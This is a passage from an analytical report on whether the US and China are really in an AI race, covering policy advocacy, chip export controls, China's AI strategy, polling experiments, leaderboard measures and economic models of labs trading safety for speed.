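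The two claims could both be true, since China regulates what chatbots may say more strictly than how powerful they may be. But people who used the argument rarely explained this. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the government before the AI Action Plan, and invoked it in every policy proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that companies' submissions presented policy questions with several reasonable answers as questions of national survival.

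The historical method is good at showing who made an argument and what they stood to gain, but much weaker at showing whether the argument changed anything. The Pentagon might have bought more AI anyway, since most armies want new technology. A claim can also be true even if the people making it benefit from it, and Lu accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the race.

The chip controls are also hard to reconcile with the idea that Silicon Valley persuaded Washington it was in a race with China, because they cost Nvidia sales in one of its largest markets and Nvidia has opposed them. Lu instead traces the controls to a network of officials, researchers and foundations, several of them worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Jason Matheny, for example, had studied existential risk at Oxford before he worked on the controls.

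Funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, connects the people in this network to each other and to the study. The foundation funded CSET and RAND, two of the research institutes that shaped Biden's policy, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic. Lu discloses that the foundation also supports the centre where she works as a journalist and is the main funder of Transformer, which her co-author Hashim edits.

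Three of Trump's advisers have ties to the technology industry. Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios was a manager at Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to the president's inauguration fund. This means that few of the people who explain the race to Washington are disinterested, though it doesn't prove that money bought a policy.

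### Selling chips to win, and banning them to win

People have defended opposite policies as the way to beat China. The Biden administration aimed to stop China from getting advanced chips. Sacks said winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", so he wanted Chinese developers to use American chips rather than have a reason to build their own. Nvidia took the same view and called the controls "misguided".

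The two sides disagree about what the race is for, so believing in a race doesn't settle whether to sell chips to China. If AGI is two years away and gives its first owner lasting power, delaying China by a year could be decisive, and it would matter little that Huawei sells more chips in 2032. If AGI is distant or has no such effect, the delay achieves much less, and the lost customers and stronger Chinese competitors matter more. Krishnan, who favours exports, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

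American policy on China's access to chips has both loosened and tightened. After the H20, the administration allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government hasn't consistently acted as though it were in a race. Meanwhile, members of Congress were trying to tighten the rules. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify that exported chips stay where they are authorised to be, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). In November the administration limited China's remote access to chips in other countries.

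### What Beijing says it wants

China sets out its AI strategy mainly in the AI Plus initiative, which Premier Li Qiang introduced in 2024 and the State Council detailed in August 2025. Its targets concern the use of AI. AI agents and smart devices should reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and China should be an "intelligent society" by 2035, according to Meta-Guide's *China's Accelerated Rise in AI Power and Global Competition*.

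The initiative is modelled on Internet Plus, a 2015 programme to bring the internet into ordinary industries. Its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population, and it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. These are all general-purpose technologies, which Ding thinks give an advantage to the countries that use them most widely.

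China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths" towards general AI. Lu considers this cautious wording that commits the government to no particular approach. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is also less dramatic than "AGI" and translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". But the plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls, above all in semiconductors. If Chinese planners thought AGI was the decisive prize, one might expect similar language about it.

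A government with a secret AGI project would leave it out of its official plans, so what China builds is better evidence than its plans. Transformer reports no concerted effort by Beijing to bring the country's computing power together in one place, which a state project to build AGI on the American model would need. Chinese companies also give away many of their best models. It would be strange for the government to allow this if it believed that a small lead in AI could decide who rules the world.

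### Efficiency, adoption and robots

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gives the most detailed account of what China is doing instead. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese developers are running "several different AI races".

Chinese companies look least like rivals to the Americans in their spending on computing power. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba is only one company, so this isn't a comparison of countries, but no Chinese company spends on the American scale. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion in total when Lu wrote, while Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

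Chinese developers have responded by trying to get more out of each chip. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the model for each piece of text. Others store their weights as less precise numbers, which need less memory and computation. American companies use both techniques, but Chan thinks efficiency is more central to Chinese research because developers there have less computing power.

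They also want their models to be used everywhere. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model for its customer service agent, and Airbnb's chief executive described the model as fast and cheap. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), the technology scholar David Edelman said that some American companies use Chinese models despite their misgivings because the models cost about 5% as much as American ones.

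The third priority is putting AI into machines. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and carmakers such as Xiaomi and NIO are testing humanoids on their assembly lines. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to generate training data. China's large electronics industry already makes many of the parts.

Chan summed this up on the podcast by calling China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it takes AI very seriously but isn't organised around reaching human-level AI first. JPMorganChase similarly describes an American bet that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and a Chinese bet that widespread use will matter more.

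China's strategy may emphasise diffusion, but it is less certain that the strategy is working or that China is ahead in adoption. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that surveys comparing AI adoption in the two countries contradict one another because they question different groups and define adoption differently.

### The evidence that China is racing

Another explanation for the spending gap is that Chinese companies would spend more if they could. American controls limit the chips they can buy, and they have less access to capital. Electricity isn't the obstacle, since China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Chinese companies could therefore be trying to win despite spending less. Chan attributes China's approach partly to these constraints and partly to government priorities, and the two are hard to separate while the controls remain.

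Some Chinese companies say plainly that they want AGI, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, which are among the country's best developers. In October 2025 NBC News reported that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence" and that some Americans were taking notice. The talk has since become more specific. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. This differs from Chan's account, at least for the companies.

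The emphasis on robots is weaker evidence against a race than it seems. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute for general AI, both argue that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. If they are right, humanoid robots are a route to AGI, and Americans who look only for giant data centres could miss the Chinese attempt.

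The state is also investing heavily. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites an announcement of 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics. Chan describes a new $138 billion national venture capital fund with robotics as a key target. Reuters has reported that Chinese authorities told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets. This suggests that the government considers their knowledge strategically important, though it may not expect AGI.

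China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack, so some military competition is real whatever Beijing thinks about AGI. Writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) goes further and describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers.

On the podcast, Edelman agreed with Chan that "race" is a poor description, but he thought the idea was more deeply built into politics and economics in China. In the United States, he said, people use it more to justify policies they want for other reasons. If so, counting how often each country's leaders use the word could give the wrong answer about who is racing.

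The strongest sign that Beijing is changing its mind came in November 2026. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with what humans want and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article may express only the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for slowing down. A government that takes superintelligence seriously could try to build it first or seek limits on it, so the warning is better evidence that Beijing is paying attention to superintelligence than that it is racing to build it.

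This evidence makes it hard to argue that China is indifferent to AGI. It is much weaker evidence of a national effort to reach AGI before the United States, because it shows the companies' ambitions clearly but not the government's.

### How Chinese writers see the American debate

Chinese scholars often treat the race as an American idea. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University says the idea is appealing because it turns a complicated technology into a familiar story about two great powers. She thinks it hides how much the two countries still depend on the same supply chains, researchers and open-source software. She also worries that AI systems can fail in ways that look deliberate, and that a government that already believes it is in a contest may mistake a malfunction for an attack. She proposes modest steps, such as joint exercises on AI failures and a way for the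 two governments to communicate after an incident.

Others think the Americans exaggerate the technology. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The scholar Jiang Yuhao replied in a Chinese policy journal that a new name wouldn't solve AI's economic problems. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), he argued that huge American investment had raised productivity mainly in the technology sector and left most other industries behind. His argument fits the priorities of AI Plus, whose main goal is the use of AI across the economy.

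Chinese officials have been more diplomatic. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words. American warnings that AI could escape human control have also received attention in China. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks.

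### "The most dangerous fiction"

*The Most Dangerous Fiction* develops Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 warning into a stronger thesis. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he says that the story of the United States and China racing to dominate the world began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. He finds the strong version of the story almost only in the West. He argues that the actual race to AGI is among companies based mainly in the United States.

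Ó hÉigeartaigh is particularly concerned that people disagree about the stakes. Some want their country to win because they expect superintelligence, while others just want it to keep up in an important industry. The two groups may support the same policies for a while, but deterrence and treaties work badly when the parties have different ideas of what they are dealing with. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed wildly about how destructive the bombs were.

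"Fiction" is a fair word for the claim that Beijing has been running a national project to reach AGI first and dominate the world, but the Chinese government did announce in 2017 that it wants China to lead in AI. The word also fits less well now than when he wrote, because Chinese developers have started to speak openly about self-improving AI.

The thesis also includes a prediction that the story could make itself true. This is one of the main concerns of *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays that Cambridge University's AI & Geopolitics Project published in June 2026. Its contributors include the historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman, the economist Diane Coyle and the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, they collectively argue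 that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

Semiconductors are the best test of this so far. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading in every major part of the business by 2030. But Chan says that two waves of American controls, under Trump and then Biden, "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". Chinese-made chips supplied nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90% before 2023. Chan calls the effort "Manhattan Project-like", so the nearest thing to a Chinese Manhattan Project is for chips rather than AGI, and American attempts to win the race helped to speed it up.

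Supporters of the controls can reply that China would have built the industry anyway and that the controls have slowed China down. Chan agrees that they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term, but he expects them to speed up China's chip development in the longer term. The controls would then be worthwhile only if the next few years matter far more than those that follow.

The story may also weaken the position of people in China who want caution. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was at a conference in Shanghai when the US AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for those in China arguing for safety guardrails.

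Even so, the two governments have kept talking. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November and said the next day that they had agreed to create "joint guardrails". His treasury secretary said both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting adds little detail.

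## How race talk affects public opinion and judgements of progress

American officials and executives have talked publicly about an AI race with China since 2017, and most Americans now think it matters at least somewhat that their country leads. There is much less evidence that hearing about a race changes what people want their government to do.

### An experiment with three messages

To find out whether a message changes opinions, researchers have to show it to a randomly chosen group of people, but not to the rest, and then ask everyone the same questions. The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did this in 2018 with a sample of 2,000 American adults. They published the results in 2019 in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a survey report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

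Everyone in the experiment first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing else. The other three groups each read a short news article as well:

- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
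- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

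On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. Only the Musk article changed their answers much, lowering agreement with the military spending statement by 27%. The summary of the GovAI report calls this a slight decrease, so the 27% figure doesn't mean that 27% of people changed sides. The nationalist article, whose argument was much the same as that of today's AI Action Plan, had no detectable effect.

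The experiment may have failed because everyone, including the control group, had just read that an arms race was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe therefore tested different arguments about what to do in a race, not the effect of hearing that there is one.

The Musk result also needs to be replicated, because it is one of six comparisons (three articles, two statements). If no article had any effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, which limits cherry-picking, but the Hawking article contained a similar warning about war and hardly changed anyone's answers.

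The participants didn't see military spending and cooperation as opposites. Their answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Even among those who read the Musk article, GovAI found a correlation of only −0.12.

A direct test of race framing would randomly assign people to read either a story about AI progress in both countries or the same facts presented as a race. Both groups would then say whether companies should have to test their models before release. With 1,000 people in each group, the experiment could detect a difference of about five percentage points. No such experiment seems to have appeared since 2019, though it would be cheap to run.

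### Asking again after mentioning a rival

In a spring 2025 survey of 3,128 American adults, Gallup found that 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. When respondents were then asked to suppose that other nations developed such weapons first, support rose to 53%. Strong support roughly doubled to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The headline names China, but Gallup describes the question as being about other nations.

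This is a large change, but the second question describes a different situation. Someone who opposes a weapon when nobody has it but supports it when an enemy does may be consistent. In a stag hunt, the best choice likewise depends on what the rival does.

America's New Majority Project, a polling project linked to the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, asked people about the pace of AI development before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, so two thirds still didn't choose that option. This poll is closer to a test of race talk, but it had no comparison group that didn't hear about the threat, and some people may have changed their answers because they guessed the purpose of the questions.

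### Safety rules or the lead over China

In other polls, people had to choose between safety and staying ahead. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that a majority of voters in an April survey by the polling company Change Research preferred stricter AI rules even if these might cost America its lead. Republicans were less keen than Democrats and independents, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. In a March 2025 survey, majorities in both parties wanted stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive.

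Napolitan News (2026) asked whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. More people worried about limited regulation. In a poll that Time reported in 2024, about twice as many voters preferred safety restrictions as preferred outpacing China. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, paid for that poll.

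AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of adults, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, think AI is developing too quickly, while 8% think it is developing too slowly. The poll also asked people to rate several government priorities one by one rather than choose between them. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competition that highly.

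| Poll | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | US voters | Safety restrictions, or building powerful AI fast to outpace China? | 50% restrictions, 23% speed |
| Napolitan News, March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Which is the bigger risk, limited regulation or rules that might let China lead? | 43% limited regulation, 33% strict rules |
| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead? | Majority yes |
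| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | How important is each priority? | Human control about 80%, competing with China just under 50% |

These polls give good evidence that many Americans would accept some risk of losing the lead in return for safety rules. But they don't measure the effect of race framing, because everybody saw the same question. If 60% choose stricter rules in a poll that mentions China, the result doesn't show whether the mention lowered support from, say, 75% or made no difference.

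A trade-off question also assumes that rules would slow America down relative to China. Some people may choose the rules because they don't believe this.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about their preferences for AI regulation. Each person saw pairs of imaginary proposals, which could aim at safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and work nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could separate the effect of each one on people's choices.

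Proposals that aimed at safety did better by 12 percentage points, or roughly 56% to 44%. The American preference for safety was among the strongest. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the result wasn't statistically significant. People in most of the other countries preferred international rules, whereas Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The American and Chinese responses may reflect their countries' positions in the competition, but the experiment didn't vary whether people heard about a race, and the proposals' features didn't include losing a lead to a rival.

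Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety by a smaller margin than everyone else. Politicians and executives mostly come from this group, so polls of the general public may be a poor guide to how race talk affects decision-makers.

### Wanting to lead and wanting oversight

People can want America to win the AI race and also want strong controls on AI. In a nationally representative survey of 2,000 adults in March and April 2025, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) presents this as strong public support for the administration's position. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% in the same survey gave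 at least a 6 to monitoring and overseeing the most capable systems.

"Crucial" overstates a rating of 6 out of 10. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of adults thought it extremely or very important for America to lead, and another 34% thought it somewhat important. The total of 77% is close to RAND's figure. A writer could use either survey to report that most Americans want their country to lead, or that fewer than half care very much. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important to lead. The age gap was wider, at 56% of people over 65 and 26% of those under 30.

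Caring about American leadership doesn't seem to make people hostile to cooperation. Sargent and colleagues asked people whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. Of those who named somebody, more than half chose a multinational or public-private partnership. People who cared more about American leadership were more likely to choose either kind of partnership over "none of the above", though they were also more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

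The argument that China won't follow any rules persuades some people. When Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested messages about AI safety, some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

### Who people think is ahead

Americans also disagree about which country is ahead. In Pew's June survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% called the two equal and 33% weren't sure. Chatbot users were at least as likely as others to say China was ahead.

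That same month, Politico published a Public First poll in which just over half of American respondents saw their own country as the dominant AI superpower. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that people in 11 of the 15 countries polled saw China as the leader. Being "more advanced" differs from being "dominant", and the answers a poll offers can greatly affect its results when a third of people would rather say that they don't know.

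People tended to rate China highly even before its recent successes. In a 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked some people to rate American AI research and others to rate Chinese AI research. They found that 46% rated American research above average or the best in the world, and 52% rated Chinese research that way. At the time, the two countries led the world by almost any measure of total output.

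### What each scoreboard counts

Experts have better information than the public, but they also have several scoreboards to choose from.

Leaderboards rank models by test scores or users' votes, but a rank doesn't show whether first and second place are almost identical or far apart. Percentages can mislead too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that leads in AI don't last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The figures come from Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

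Arena ratings work like chess ratings. If one model is rated d points above another, voters should prefer it with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Suppose the leading model has 1,400 points. If a rival is 9% behind, with 1,274 points, voters should prefer the leader 67% of the time. If the rival is 2% behind, with 1,372 points, they should prefer the leader 54% of the time. The gap has narrowed, but the percentage gaps depend on where the scale starts. If the website added 1,000 points to every model's score, the same two gaps would be about 5% and 1%, but the leader would win just as often, so the chance of winning is a much better way to express the difference.

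Another popular measure is how many months the follower is behind. This is easy to understand, but it depends on when companies release their models. Suppose an American model reaches a certain score on 1 January and a Chinese model matches it on 1 April, a gap of three months. If no better Chinese model comes out before September, the gap will have grown to eight months by then, even if Chinese researchers have been making steady progress.

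Computing power shows what a country could do, such as training larger models, running more experiments or serving more customers, but not how efficiently developers use their chips. Adoption shows how widely people use AI, though a survey may count somebody who tried a chatbot once the same as a company that has reorganised its work around AI. Download counts are an even weaker measure of use, since one person may never run the model they download, while another may use it to serve a million customers. The counts also leave out models that companies only offer online.

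Models are hard to compare on price because developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word, and models can use different numbers of tokens on the same task. Suppose one model charges $10 per million tokens and uses 20,000 tokens on a task, while another charges $1 and uses 100,000. The second model charges a tenth as much per token but half as much per task, 10 cents instead of 20. If it also succeeds half as often, the two cost the same per completed task.

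The gap between the United States and China looks completely different depending on which measure one uses:

| Measure | Gap in 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time behind, on a common index of test scores | 93 days for the best downloadable model (3 December) | Unreleased models and skills outside the tests |
| Computing power | American firms to have 7 to 12 times as much in 2027 (December forecast) | How well developers use it |
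| Price | Chinese models at about 5% of American prices, by one expert's estimate | Quality and tokens per task |
| Downloads on Hugging Face | China ahead | Private models and actual use |

Supporters of chip controls can cite the computing gap as proof that the controls work, while opponents can cite the 93 days as proof that they don't. A company that wants lighter regulation can also use the 93 days to argue that America has no time to spare. All these numbers could be right, but none of them measures how safe the models are, so a developer can improve its standing by skipping a month of testing.

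### DeepSeek and the lead that America hadn't lost

The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 is a good test of how well people read the scoreboard.

DeepSeek had released V3, the model on which R1 was built, in late December 2024. According to V3's technical paper, the final training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in the paper that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It then turned V3 into a reasoning model by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

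These were real technical achievements, but o1 was four months old, and OpenAI had announced a stronger successor, o3, in December. R1 therefore showed that a Chinese company could follow quickly and cheaply, but it didn't show that the company had taken the lead.

Many people saw DeepSeek's R1 model as a major development. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. RAND notes that DeepSeek's chat app became the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Google stores. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, wiping out about $590 billion of its value, at the time the largest one-day loss by any company in stock market history.

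The other price movements that day suggest that investors were worried less about China overtaking America than about AI needing fewer chips and less power. Shares in electricity companies that hoped to supply data centres fell even further than Nvidia's, while Apple and Meta rose. Lower demand for chips and power would hurt the suppliers and help some of their customers. If investors had thought American technology companies were losing to China, it would be odd for Apple and Meta to gain.

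The timing of the crash is also strange. It came only after the app had become a sensation, when V3's paper had been public for a month and R1 had been out for a week. Investors may have needed time to understand the papers, or many of them may have been reacting to the story about DeepSeek rather than to anything new about its models.

Later evidence went against both fears. The $5.6 million did not cover the full cost of building R1, and comparing it with an American company's whole budget made DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that month that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its low cost roughly followed the existing trend. He had an interest in saying so, as a competitor who wanted tighter chip controls, but companies did go on to buy more chips. Nvidia was worth $4 trillion by July 2025, more than before the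 crash, though AI shares fell sharply again in autumn 2026 over worries about financing and returns.

American companies also stayed ahead at the frontier, but Chinese developers have remained close behind since then, so the people who took DeepSeek seriously were partly right.

### Do people overrate their rivals?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes the public as "primed to see competition everywhere", and cites work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon. In *Why Hawks Win* (2007) and a longer chapter in 2009, they examined how each of the biases psychologists had found in human judgement would affect a leader in a conflict. They concluded that the biases overwhelmingly favour hawks, the advisers who are suspicious of the enemy and reluctant to compromise.

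People tend to explain a rival's actions by its character and their own by their circumstances. An American official may see China's spending on chips as a bid for dominance, while a Chinese official may see it as a response to American export controls. People also think less of an offer when it comes from an enemy. In one experiment that Kahneman and Renshon cite, Jewish Israelis liked a peace plan less when researchers attributed it to the Palestinians, even though the Israeli government had written it.

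An American who distrusts every Chinese proposal on AI safety could be making the same mistake. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. RAND found that knowing more about AI didn't change how worried people were about China leading in it, and took this to mean that the worry comes from broader views about China. But governments do break agreements, and without good inspections it would be reasonable to doubt that either side was complying. Kahneman and Renshon accept that hawks are sometimes right, as they were about Hitler in the 1930s.

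Experiments on individuals are also limited evidence about the decisions of governments, which have intelligence agencies and officials who argue with one another. These agencies and officials can correct a leader's bias, or make it worse if they all share it.

Most importantly, the theory is much more about hostility than about speed. Overconfidence, one of the biases on the list, would make people underrate a rival's progress. During the Cold War, Americans both overrated and underrated Soviet progress. In the late 1950s, many believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap". By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful. In the summer of 1949, by contrast, the CIA thought the Soviets would most probably get the atomic bomb in mid-1953, but they tested one in August 1949.

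## Why competitors accept more risk: the formal models

Competitors can take too much risk even when they judge one another's progress correctly. This can happen in the two-developer game because each side gains by going fast whatever the other does. Economists have built richer models in which developers also choose how careful to be, react to each other over time and decide when to stop. The results differ widely, mostly because the models assume different things about what happens when one side holds back.

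### From patent races to AI races

These models grew out of work on patents. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models several firms spending money on research, each hoping to make a discovery first. In the model, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total research effort. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published a similar model in 1980.

Suppose two firms compete for a prize that goes to the first to make a discovery, and each makes discoveries at a rate of 10% a year. They have equal chances of winning, and the first discovery takes five years on average. If one firm doubles its effort, its chance of winning rises to two thirds and the average wait falls to three years and four months, so the public gets the discovery 20 months sooner. But the rival's chance of winning also falls from a half to a third. This shift raises the first firm's expected winnings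 without adding to the two firms' total, so each firm has a reason to spend more than a single owner of both would.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which competition creates danger, rather than the wasted money of a patent race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster depends only on how careful the winner was. The model also includes enmity between teams, on a scale from zero to one. At zero, a team is just as happy if a rival wins safely as if it had won itself, and at one, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

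If the teams know one another's skill, the second-best team can still win by being more reckless than the best. The best team therefore gives up just enough safety to make this unattractive. With safety on a scale from 0 to 1, the result is

winner's safety = lead in skill ÷ enmity (but never more than 1)

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, it falls to 40%.

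Extra teams make a close contest more likely. If skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best team leads the second-best by a third on average when there are two teams, and by a sixth when there are five. With full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. The danger is smaller if teams differ a lot in skill, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

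Knowing rivals' skill also raises the chance of disaster. If the teams know nobody's skill, including their own, the chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Teams that discover they are almost level cut safety drastically. A team that discovers it is far ahead can be more careful, but on average this doesn't offset the added risk from close contests.

The teams in this model choose once, at the same time, so they can't respond to anything their rivals do. This is a serious limitation because AI development takes years.

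### Why three labs go faster than they would together

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to quantify the problem. It models three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, while each lab chooses its share for capability research at the start and does not change it.

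This share determines when the lab finishes. Computing power doubles every six months, and research becomes ten times as productive over the period because AI helps with it. But quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the speed of progress. A lab that puts 50% of its computing power into research takes 18 months. For any other share x, the number of months T follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50% ÷ x) × (2^1.5 − 1)

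Halving the share to 25% delays the finish by only about four months, to 22.1 months, because a slower lab does more of its work later, when it has more chips.

The next step is the danger, which Gan divides in two. State hazard comes from running a model that is already dangerous, so it adds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model before anyone knows how it will behave, so it adds up with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both:

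hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%. A lab that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each new level, but it also spends more time with dangerous models. At the racing speed, the first effect reduces risk about four times as much as the second increases it. If all three labs took one month longer, their chance of getting through safely would rise from 25% to just over 27%, a relative increase of about 8.3%.

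Each lab still has three reasons to hurry:

- **Discounting.** Money is worth more the sooner it comes, by 0.25% a month.
- **The hazard externality.** This is the part of the risk created by one lab's speed that falls on others. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but each lab counts only its own loss.
- **The contest.** Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

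If one lab waits a month longer while its two rivals do not, everyone's chance of getting through safely improves by about 2.75%, a third of the improvement if all three waited. The lab loses 0.25% to discounting and another 2.5% because its rivals are now more likely to win the prize. The gain and the loss are equal, so the lab stays at its racing speed.

If all three labs waited together, each would gain 8.3% and lose only 0.25%, because no lab's chance of winning would change. Gan uses "common rule" to mean a single research share that binds every lab. Under the common rule that maximizes the labs' joint profits, they slow down until another month of waiting is worth just 0.25%.

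In general, let V be the amount by which one more month of waiting by everyone reduces the hazard, added up over the whole takeoff period. With N labs, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, and κ for how much a head start matters, a racing lab accepts the extra month only if

V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

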